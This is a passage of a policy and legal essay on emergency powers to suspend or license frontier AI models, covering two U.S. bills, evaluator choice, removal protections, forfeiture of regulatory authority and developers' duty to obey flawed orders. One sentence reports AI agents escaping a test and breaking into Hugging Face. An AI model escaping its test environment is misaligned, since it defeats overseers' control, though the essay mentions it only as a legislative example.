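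The bill makes an exception for claims that the section, or the secretary's authority under it, violates the Constitution. Read literally, the exception does not cover a developer's claim that a particular order punished it for criticising the president. A court might hear that claim anyway, because judges usually require very clear wording before they accept that Congress has barred a constitutional claim. Congress could simply add such claims to the exception.

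On the same Friday, the homeland security secretary could not act under the AI Kill Switch Act, because a dangerous capability is not an incident. After an incident, the developer would have weaker protection than under the FRONTIER Act. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and no reply within five days would count as a refusal. The developer could go to the appeals court without waiting for a final order, but the secretary's order would have no end date.

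Congress could combine the speed of the FRONTIER Act with the court deadline in Anthropic's framework. The secretary could suspend a model on a Friday night, but the order would end a week later unless a judge upheld it. With only a week and little evidence, the judge would probably defer to the secretary in most cases. Even so, a secretary who knew that a judge would review the evidence within days would find it harder to suspend a model without any.

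### Closed lists and published reasons

When a law lists the only grounds for refusing a license, a refusal on any other ground is plainly unlawful. The FRONTIER Act covers AI models that help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, commit serious crimes without human oversight, or escape control. The danger must also be as severe as California's SB 53 requires. An official could not use the Act to save bookkeepers' jobs. But the bill defines an imminent risk only as one that is "present or impending", and a determined official could describe almost any dangerous capability as impending.

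A closed list can miss a danger. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, may not cover the event its supporters cite, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The bill excludes events during structured testing and applies to technology that a company offers to others. Because the agents had escaped from a test and one of the models was unreleased, OpenAI could argue that the bill did not apply.

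The two bills also take opposite approaches to updating their scope. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials may raise the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but may not lower it, so they can't extend the law to a small company they dislike. But if a model below the threshold turns out to be dangerous, only Congress can bring it within the law. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the homeland security secretary to update the definitions of the companies and systems it covers every year, using any factor the secretary considers relevant. This is quicker than waiting for Congress, but it lets the official who issues the orders decide who can receive them.

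A list is of little use if officials can turn to another statute. TechCentral observes that Hassabis's standards body would leave the government's export-control powers in place, so officials could repeat what they did in June. To prevent this, the FRONTIER Act makes its own procedure the "exclusive means" of restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any other order issued for that reason. Oddly, though, an official could still use export controls by claiming that a model posed a serious danger that was neither catastrophic nor imminent.

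Written reasons help courts because officials can't easily replace them later. A provisional order under the bill must state its preliminary basis, the acts that create the danger and the conditions for lifting the order. The secretary must send Congress a copy within three days but has to publish only final orders, so the public might never see the reasons for a short suspension. Secrecy is sensible while a weakness remains open, since a published explanation could show attackers how to exploit it. The law could require publication once the developer has repaired the weakness.

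Anthropic's framework also requires the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards. If Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 really shared a weakness, such a rule would have required the government to restrict both or neither. The rule would make favouritism easier to prove, but it could delay action in an emergency if the agency had to test every rival model before acting against the first.

### Choosing the evaluator

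If an agency may act only on an evaluator's findings, whoever chooses the evaluator can influence whether the agency may act. Suppose four of five qualified evaluators would find a certain model dangerous. A developer that can choose will hire the fifth. If the evaluator is chosen by lottery, there is an 80% chance that it will report the danger. Random assignment also stops an official from picking a harsh evaluator for a company the government dislikes.

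Anthropic suggests assigning evaluators at random from among those with high ratings, particularly when the stakes are high. Government agencies would rate the evaluators, so an official who wanted a certain result could try to influence which ones were eligible. Published rating criteria would make this harder. A new evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Changing evaluators frequently would waste that knowledge and give more outsiders access to models that are targets for theft.

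Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and hire their own evaluators from those licensed by the government. An evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had approved proved inadequately protected, which gives it a reason to be strict. But the developer would be paying it, and the bill gives evaluators immunity from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need this assessment. The June draft applied it to much smaller developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

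Government testers could avoid the problem of payment. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government could assess them directly without building a private industry of evaluators. But those testers would have to come largely from the same companies. A waiting period before they could return would reduce the risk of capture but discourage good candidates from taking the job.

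### Orders and powers that expire

When an order has an end date, officials have to act to keep it in force, rather than the developer having to act to end it. This matters because officials and judges are often slow. If the commerce secretary never ruled on a developer's request for a hearing, the provisional order would still end on day 45. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the order would stay in force if the secretary ignored a petition.

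The drawback of letting suspensions expire is that a dangerous model could return to the market because an office was understaffed. A company that runs a model on its own servers can suspend it again the next day, but open weights released during a lapse can't be recalled. A law could reasonably set a longer time limit for suspensions of open-weight models, with a judge approving each extension.

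Congress can also put an expiry date on the whole power, so that lawmakers must look at how officials have used it before renewing it. Neither bill does this. The June draft had a three-year limit, but only on the clause that displaced state laws.

The history of export controls suggests that expiry dates are a weaker limit than they look. The Export Administration Act lapsed in 2001, but presidents kept its controls in force under emergency powers until Congress passed a permanent statute in 2018. An expiry date also gives lobbyists a fixed time to demand concessions. An agency that needs the industry's support for renewal may be lenient with developers in the year before the vote.

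### Separating promotion from policing

After failures in nuclear power and offshore drilling, governments split agencies that had both promoted an industry and policed it. AI legislation has not consistently followed that example. The FRONTIER Act would give its emergency power to the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports and negotiated the government's stake in Intel. The EU's AI Office both enforces the rules and supports European AI development. The AI Kill Switch Act does better because it relies on the Department of Homeland Security, which is not responsible for selling American AI.

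Separating the agency that licenses frontier AI from the one that promotes it has two drawbacks. A body that only polices a technology gets blamed when a model does harm but gets little credit when a useful model reaches the public, so it may refuse too many licenses. It would also compete with the promoting agency for the few people who can evaluate a frontier model. Congress could reduce this competition by letting both agencies use the same technical laboratory while keeping their decision-makers separate.

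### Fixed terms after *Trump v. Slaughter*

A fixed term once protected the head of an American regulator from a president who wanted a favour. Congress allowed the president to remove members of many commissions only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", or for similar reasons. The Supreme Court approved such a rule for the Federal Trade Commission in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

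On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the court overruled that decision by six votes to three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The majority counted making binding rules, deciding cases and suing in court as executive power, and an AI licensing commission would probably do all three. Congress could still give commissioners seven-year terms, but the president could dismiss them at any time.

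On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI agency would have no such tradition. The dissenting justices asked why only monetary policy should be exempt. Majone's argument for independence seems to apply to AI safety too, but a majority of the court has rejected it for ordinary regulators.

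According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress still has tools such as requiring Senate consent to appointments, a quorum, or more than a simple majority of votes. Suppose a five-member commission has three members from the president's party and needs four votes to refuse a model a license. The president's allies would then need at least one opposition vote to refuse a license. But if the president dismissed both opposition members, the remaining three would be too few to refuse any license.

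If a commission lacked the votes to act, a law that required four votes to grant a licence would block every new model. A law like the FRONTIER Act leaves models free until someone stops them, so the same commission could not stop a dangerous one. Trump has dismissed dozens of commission members in his second term, so legislators should decide in advance which failure they prefer.

The ruling makes little difference to the two bills, since both give their powers to cabinet secretaries whom the president could already dismiss. It matters more to anyone who hoped for an independent regulator, as Senators Blumenthal and Hawley did in 2023. It also strengthens the argument for court enforcement, because a president cannot dismiss a federal judge. The EU treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from any government, but the AI Office is part of the Commission and has no independence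 of its own.

### The case for wide discretion

Defenders of discretion argue that officials need it because so little is known about the next model. Closed lists go out of date, and developers who know the exact tests can train their models to pass. Every rule meant to restrain officials also gives developers something to challenge in court. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act must contain up to seven items, from a compliance timetable to the criteria for ending it, and a company with billions of dollars at stake could contest each one. An agency that expects to be sued over every order may hesitate to issue a necessary one.

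Supporters say that developers may also gain from a strong emergency power. In a statement posted by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the power to a car's brakes, which let the driver go faster. Customers may trust an AI system more if they know that someone can shut it down. The comparison is more convincing for the duty to build a shutdown mechanism than for the government's right to use it, because drivers would be less willing to speed up if someone else could apply the brakes.

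Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues against such a power in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks the government is very unlikely to stop a cyberattack in time with a law like this, and much more likely to misuse the law or create unforeseen problems. The June order against Anthropic gives some support to the fear of misuse. He also warns that companies will only meet the official standard instead of competing on safety. But that objection applies to fixed standards, and a supervisor with discretion could demand more from a developer capable of more.

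Both sides have a good argument, but for different stages of a case. In the first hours, officials know little, a wrong order does relatively little harm, and a delay could be disastrous, so they need room to act on incomplete evidence. After a week, they have had time to test the model and the developer's losses are growing, so they should have to prove a listed danger to someone outside the government's chain of command. Refusing a model before its release is less urgent than suspending one already in use, so there is less reason to let officials act before they justify the decision.

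Most of these safeguards protect developers from officials who are too harsh, but do little about officials who are too lenient. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the model to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The bill doesn't require the secretary to act on the referral or explain a decision not to. A secretary who wanted to protect a friend's company could ignore the referral, and the developer would have no reason to sue. Congress could require the secretary to answer each referral in writing and send the answer to the committees that already receive the emergency orders.

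## Forfeiture: when authority is lost, how much, and who decides

Safeguards will not stop every corrupt official. When one gets through, a regulator can lose part of its authority and keep the rest. Suppose a member of an AI licensing commission goes to prison for selling an approval, and the next morning the commission orders a developer with no connection to the bribery to suspend a model that can attack power grids. The developer's lawyers argue that a corrupt body has no right to give orders. The commission replies that the grid still needs protecting, and both sides have a point.

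Forfeiture is the loss of authority through the holder's own wrongdoing, so an agency can forfeit only authority that it had. In the bookkeeping case, the agency had no authority over jobs, so its refusal didn't bind. Locke distinguished usurpation, which is using a power that belongs to someone else, from tyranny, which is using a power that nobody can rightfully have. An agency that sets employment policy usurps a decision that belongs to Congress, while suppressing criticism of the president is tyranny, because Congress couldn't authorise it either. It is harder to say whether an agency that commits such an abuse also loses the authority it did have, over cyberattacks and biological weapons.

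Forfeiture also differs from a loss of public trust, which can happen to an honest commission, and from repeal, which requires no fault. Congress might end licensing because defenders had caught up with attackers, for example. Repeal and forfeiture are easy to confuse when Congress abolishes an agency over a scandal. If the agency lost its authority when it committed the abuse, the orders it issued between then and the repeal were never binding, whereas all of them were if it lost its authority only on repeal.

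### How Locke, Fuller and Raz explain the loss

In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke's view of political power as a trust also explains how rulers lose it. If a ruler "manifestly" neglects or opposes the purpose of the trust, the power returns to the people, who may place it elsewhere. Even legislators forfeit their power if they try to gain absolute control over people's lives and property, whether they act from "ambition, fear, folly or corruption". Sincere fear of AI would therefore not excuse a regulator that seized every AI company.

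Locke thought people would put up with great mistakes and many bad laws, and would overthrow their government only after a long series of abuses had made its hostile design plain. That threshold is for replacing a whole government. The legislature may take back the authority it has delegated to lesser officials, and punish them when they misuse it. Congress needn't wait for a long series of abuses before dismissing a regulator, because it can do so without a revolution.

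Locke also quotes an opponent, the royalist William Barclay, who condemned nearly all resistance to kings but admitted that a king could cease to be one. A king does so if he sets out to destroy his own kingdom or subjects it to a foreign power. If he hands over his kingdom, he loses his authority even if he meant no harm, and the foreign power gains none. The same reasoning fits regulatory capture well. A commission that lets a large developer decide which models get licences gives up its authority without passing it to the developer.

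Fuller explained the loss through reciprocity. Citizens follow the published rules, and in return officials judge them by those rules. If officials stop doing this altogether, citizens have no reason left to follow the rules. Luban (2000), in *Natural Law as Professional Ethics*, argues that Fuller's theory is really about the ethics of the people who make and apply laws and their moral relationship with the people they govern.

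Fuller also distinguished a morality of duty, which covers the basic demands of social life, from a morality of aspiration, which calls for excellence. A commission that changes its tests a little too often falls short of excellence, but developers should still obey it. If it fines a developer for breaking a secret rule, it fails in a basic duty, and the developer was not obliged to follow that rule. The published rules still bind developers unless the commission routinely ignores them.

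According to Luban, the dominant view is that Fuller was wrong to call his eight requirements a morality. On that view, a commission that keeps its rules secret may just be bad at its job. But it also acts unfairly if it punishes people for breaking those rules, like a teacher who punishes the class for not doing homework that was never set.

For Raz, authority ends wherever its justification does, even if no one has done wrong. Suppose the commission, like the agency in the earlier example, is right about models 95% of the time, while developers are right only 80% of the time. Its members then begin to favour one company, and their accuracy on its competitors' models falls to 60%. Those competitors no longer have a duty to defer to the commission, but developers whose models it still judges with 95% accuracy do. By this standard, the commission would lose no authority by taking a bribe that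 never changed a decision. Locke's theory handles this case better, because an official who sells a correct decision has still betrayed a trust.

### Five levels of loss

Suppose the commission has five members and 150 technical staff. Congress lets it refuse a licence, attach conditions to one, and suspend a licensed model, but only to prevent a grave biological attack or cyberattack. The commission could lose its authority at five levels.

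| What is lost | Conduct that would justify the loss | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | The commission refuses a model to punish its developer for criticism | A court |
| One power | In 6 of 20 licences, the conditions demand favours unrelated to safety | Congress, or a court until Congress acts |
| One official's authority | A member takes $1 million for a vote | The president, or Congress by impeachment |
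| The agency's authority | Members overrule their testers in 11 of 12 cases at a developer's request, and managers hide the records | Congress |
| The office itself | Two agencies in succession, with different staff and safeguards, use licensing to control speech | Congress |

A regulator that abuses its authority should lose as much of it as the abuse gives people good reason not to trust it with. Taking away more would leave a danger unguarded without making anyone safer from abuse.

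If the commission is proven to have overreached, it should lose at least its authority over the decision in question. Suppose the critic's model really had failed the cyberattack test. The commission had the authority to refuse the model, but forfeited that authority in this case by using it to punish the critic. Officials who had no part in the abuse should then decide the application from scratch, and they may well refuse the model again.

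A regulator should lose a power when it repeatedly abuses that power. Six improper conditions out of 20 are too many to be accidents, but they don't show that the commission's refusals were dishonest. Congress could take away the commission's power to set conditions and let it keep the power to refuse licenses, but the commission would then have to refuse some models that a good condition would have made safe.

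Bribery normally calls for removing the official, but deciding what to do with the official's past votes is harder. If the commission approved a model by three votes to two and one of the three in the majority was bribed, the approval should be set aside. If the vote was five to nothing, the other four members' votes would have been enough, but the bribed member may have persuaded them. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge's unconstitutional bias invalidates a ruling even if the judge's vote wasn't decisive. The same rule would suit a small commission because its remaining members can vote again within days.

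An agency deserves to lose its authority when it can no longer correct itself. Capture is more likely than bribery to cause this, because it can affect the members, managers and people who write the tests all at once. A captured agency will often be too lenient, in which case the public mainly loses the assurance that a licensed model is safe. The developer that captured the agency can't fairly rely on its licence. Other developers may have obtained theirs honestly, so they should be allowed to keep their models available while a new body retests them, unless there is evidence of danger.

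If very different holders of an office all abuse it, that is evidence that nobody can be trusted with it, even though only the holders, and not the office itself, can do wrong. Such cases are rare. After the failures in nuclear power and offshore drilling, governments split or replaced the agencies but kept the licensing. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board and its licences for airline routes, which had prevented competition, but the Federal Aviation Administration kept certifying aircraft to prevent crashes. Locke saw a similar attachment to old institutions in England, where people had taken the crown from several kings but had always kept it in the same royal line.

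### When the regulator is discredited but the danger remains

Losing a regulator can be worse than having a bad one. Suppose a commission uses the earlier test, which caught 1.8 of the 2 dangerous models in every 100, but its corrupt members sell approvals for a quarter of the dangerous models they catch and refuse three safe models because their developers are critics. The commission still stops 1.35 dangerous models, while with no commission both would reach the public. Anyone who thinks a blackout is worse than three unfair refusals would keep the corrupt commission if the only alternative were having none.

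There is usually another choice, because forfeited power can pass to someone else. Locke thought it returned to the society, which could keep the old form of government and place the power "in new hands". Congress could name a substitute in advance, such as an official in another department who would take over if a court found the commission corrupt. Suspensions already in force could continue while the substitute reviewed them, starting with those the guilty officials had influenced most.

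American courts already do something like this with flawed regulations. In *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), a federal appeals court explained that it could leave a defective rule in place while the agency repaired it. To decide, the court weighs the seriousness of the defect against the disruption of removing the rule. A necessary security rule that an AI commission had explained badly would be a good candidate for this treatment, but a rule based on a danger the commission had invented would not.

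If Congress has not arranged a substitute regulator, officials can use the danger to make themselves impossible to remove. They could admit the corruption and still argue that nobody else was ready to protect the grid. Locke thought it was a mockery to tell people they could escape tyranny only once it was complete, and he argued that they also had a right to prevent it. For a regulator, prevention means that Congress arranges a replacement in advance.

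A commission can also regain authority by reforming, but the theories differ on when this happens. For Raz, authority returns as soon as the commission again judges models better than developers do, while for Locke the legislature has to entrust the power again. Raz's requirement is better after an innocent loss of skill, but Locke's is better after corruption, because officials who sold decisions could also fake evidence of reform. As a middle course, Congress could put a discredited commission on probation. For a year, say, each of its orders would lapse after seven days unless a judge approved it.

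Whatever happens to the commission's authority, a developer keeps its own duty not to help anyone black out a city.

### Whether a developer may judge for itself

A developer that declares the commission's authority forfeit is judging its own case. If its model earns $100 million a week, it has a strong financial incentive to find that the commission is corrupt.

Locke says "The people shall be judge" of whether a ruler has lost authority. He compares a ruler to a trustee or deputy, who may be dismissed by whoever appointed him. Congress set up the commission on the public's behalf, so a developer can't dismiss it, just as a restaurant can't dismiss the food inspector. The developer may complain, give evidence and sue, but it can't decide for itself that the commission has lost its authority.

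Locke had another answer to the fear that troublemakers would use his theory as an excuse. He thought a few turbulent people could achieve little, because most of the public won't act until the harm is general and the rulers' bad intentions are visible. This is less reassuring about AI, because a developer can defy a ban on open weights by uploading a file, without the thousands of followers a rebel needs.

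In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI compares a regulator to a referee, who has to be separate from the players. That is a good reason not to let developers judge whether a regulator has lost its authority. But the government can be a player too, since it buys AI models, competes with other states, and in 2026 was in a bitter contract dispute with one of the developers it restricted. So the commission shouldn't have the last word on its own authority either.

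The problem is more complicated if, as Raz claims, people must be able to know whether an authority is legitimate. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani takes this to mean that they must be able to form reliable beliefs about its legitimacy, and criticises Raz's theory on this ground. A developer refused a licence might suspect a bribe without being able to see the bank records. Its suspicion could be correct but unreliable, since it would have suspected a bribe after any refusal. A court that can demand the records is in a much better position to know.

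Locke still left a last resort for disputes that no judge on earth can hear, in which each person must decide whether to "appeal to heaven", by which he meant resist. A developer would be in that position only if the courts were closed to it, rather than having ruled against it, and Congress could not act freely, for example because a president had stopped it from meeting.

### How many abuses are enough

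A single abuse shouldn't end a regulator's authority, because every regulator would soon lose it, but enough abuses should, because otherwise the limits on the regulator's power would be meaningless.

This dilemma arises only if we treat a regulator's authority as all or nothing. With five levels of loss, the commission can lose one decision after a single abuse and more after later ones. How much it should lose also depends on the kind of abuse. One proven bribe is enough to remove an official, but one mistaken refusal is not, because it is no evidence of bad faith.

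A pattern of refusals can reveal dishonesty that a single refusal can't. Suppose a test, applied honestly, wrongly flags 5% of safe models, and its errors are independent. Ten safe models come from companies that have criticised the government. The table shows the chance that an honest commission would refuse at least a given number of them.

| Safe models refused, out of 10 | Chance of at least this many honest errors |
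|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 0.1% |

Refusing one critic a license is unremarkable, but four such refusals would be very hard to explain as bad luck unless the critics' models shared some feature that made the test unreliable. To check for that, investigators would want to see how the test performed on similar models from the government's friends. A pattern of such refusals is close to what Locke meant by abuses that all tend the same way. A frontier regulator makes so few decisions, though, that emails and testimony will usually reveal a deliberate plan sooner than statistics will.

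When authority is lost in small pieces, officials have little to deter them from abusing it. If the only penalty for a dishonest refusal is that a court overturns it, the official risks no more than having to reconsider, even though the developer loses months of revenue. Any deliberate abuse should therefore carry a personal penalty, such as dismissal. After an abuse, Congress could also require the commission to prove that its next few decisions against the same developer were honest, instead of leaving the developer to prove each one dishonest.

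### The duty to obey a flawed order

Courts and legislatures take time, and in the meantime the developer has to decide whether to obey. The law usually requires it to obey first and argue afterwards, but this depends on who gave the order.

The rule is strictest when a judge issued the order. In April 1963, civil rights leaders in Birmingham, Alabama, were planning marches for Easter. The city's permit law let officials refuse a march if they thought that "decency", "morals" or "convenience" required it. A woman who asked for a permit to picket testified that a city commissioner had replied, "I will picket you over to the City Jail." Two days before Good Friday, the city got a state judge to forbid mass parades without a permit. The leaders, who included Martin Luther King Jr., marched without trying to get the order lifted. The judge sentenced them to five days in jail and a $50 fine each.

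In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the sentences. It accepted that the permit law and the judge's order both raised serious constitutional questions, but held that the leaders should have asked a court to lift the order before disobeying it. It left room for exceptions where an order was "transparently invalid", or where the leaders had gone to court first and their claims had been delayed or frustrated.

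The vote was five to four. The encyclopedia entry *Walker v. Birmingham 388 U.S. 307 (1967)* notes that the court later held the permit law unconstitutional, in *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969). That ruling overturned the conviction of Fred Shuttlesworth, one of the same leaders, for marching without a permit on the same Good Friday. A person could therefore ignore the invalid law without committing a crime, but could go to jail for disobeying a judge's order based on it.

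Under the strictest version of Anthropic's framework, the agency must go to court to penalise a developer. This protects the developer from hasty officials, but once the judge issues an order, the developer must obey it even if it is wrong.

English law is more forgiving when the order comes from officials. In November 1994 Peter Boddington smoked on a train near Brighton, although the train company had put up notices banning smoking in every carriage. The law let the railway make rules "regulating" the use of its trains, including smoking on them. Boddington argued that a power to regulate smoking didn't include a power to ban it completely, but the magistrate fined him £10.

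In *Boddington v. British Transport Police* (1998), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that Boddington could defend himself against a criminal charge by arguing that the rule he was accused of breaking was invalid. Courts presume that an official decision is lawful until someone proves otherwise, and then treat it as never having had any legal effect. Lord Irvine, the senior judge in the case, thought it would be contrary to the rule of law to convict someone for breaking a rule that another court might strike down the next day. But the defendant must prove that the decision is invalid, and Parliament can restrict this defence. Tobacco Control Laws' *Boddington v. British Transport Police* records that Boddington still lost because the smoking ban was lawful.

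Under English law, then, a developer could defy a suspension and later prove that the commission had issued it in bad faith, but it would risk being wrong or unable to prove its case. Another judge in the case, Lord Browne-Wilkinson, doubted that an invalid decision could have no consequences, because people rely on it before a court strikes it down. For example, if a hospital had replaced a suspended model at great expense, a later ruling couldn't undo the purchase.

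American law can be stricter than this. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court held that Congress could bar defendants in criminal trials from arguing that wartime price controls were invalid, because they could have challenged the controls earlier through a separate procedure. Congress could try something similar with AI. The FRONTIER Act postpones most court review until the secretary makes a final order, so it is unclear whether a developer accused of defying a provisional order could argue that the order was invalid.

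An unlawful suspension also has a different effect from an unlawful refusal. If an official wrongly cancels a driver's licence and a court treats the cancellation as void, the driver had a licence all along, but a learner whom an examiner wrongly fails still has no licence. Similarly, a developer may have a defence if it keeps its model available after the commission unlawfully suspends its licence, but it usually has none if it releases a model after the commission unlawfully refuses its application. In *Poulos v. New Hampshire* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld a fine on a preacher who had held a service in a public park after the city wrongly refused him a permit, because he should have gone to court for the permit. Licensing before release is therefore an especially strong form of control, since even a void refusal keeps the model off the market.

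### Suing, complying under protest and refusing

A developer can often comply and sue at the same time. Anthropic fought the Pentagon's designations in court, and it took its models offline in June 2026. Axios reports that officials gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models, which left little opportunity to sue first. Complying protects the public if the officials were right, and it protects the developer from penalties. But the developer may never recover the lost revenue. English courts, for instance, don't normally make the government promise compensation before ordering a company to obey a disputed regulation.

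Complying under protest without suing is cheaper, and may be all a small company can afford. The company should ask for the order and its legal basis in writing, because a phone call leaves a court with very little to review. It should also state publicly, if the law allows, that it disagrees, because officials may otherwise later describe its compliance as voluntary. But a protest doesn't create a precedent, and officials who face only protests may repeat the abuse with the next company.

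Refusal is the quickest way to resist, and it may also be the cheapest for a rich developer. Suppose a suspension costs a company $100 million a week, a court needs four weeks to rule, and the fine for disobedience is $20 million a day, the maximum in the AI Kill Switch Act.

| Choice | Cost if the order is valid | Cost if the order is void |
|---|---|---|
| Comply and sue | $400 million | $400 million |
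| Refuse, where invalidity is a defence | $560 million | Nothing |
| Refuse, where the company must pay either way | $560 million | $560 million |

If invalidity is a defence, the company can expect to save money by refusing whenever it thinks there is more than a 29% chance that the order is void, even if it believes the order is probably valid. Other people would bear the risk of an attack. This is the best argument for applying the stricter *Walker* rule to emergency suspensions, provided that a judge can hear the case within days. Without a quick hearing, the rule would let a dishonest official compel four weeks of obedience without penalty.

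Whether a developer should obey an order while challenging it also depends on what the order requires. An order to stop offering a model costs the developer money but seldom makes it do wrong, so the developer should normally obey while it sues, even if it suspects the official's motives. But an order to do something can cause damage that a later victory in court could not undo, as it would if the commission told a developer to hand over the private conversations of the president's critics or to train its model to lie to voters. In such a case, the developer should seek an urgent hearing. If it can't get one in time, it has a strong case for refusing openly and accepting the legal risk, as the Birmingham marchers did. A company that pretends to comply while secretly keeping its model running has a much weaker claim to be defending the law, because nobody else can judge whether it is right.
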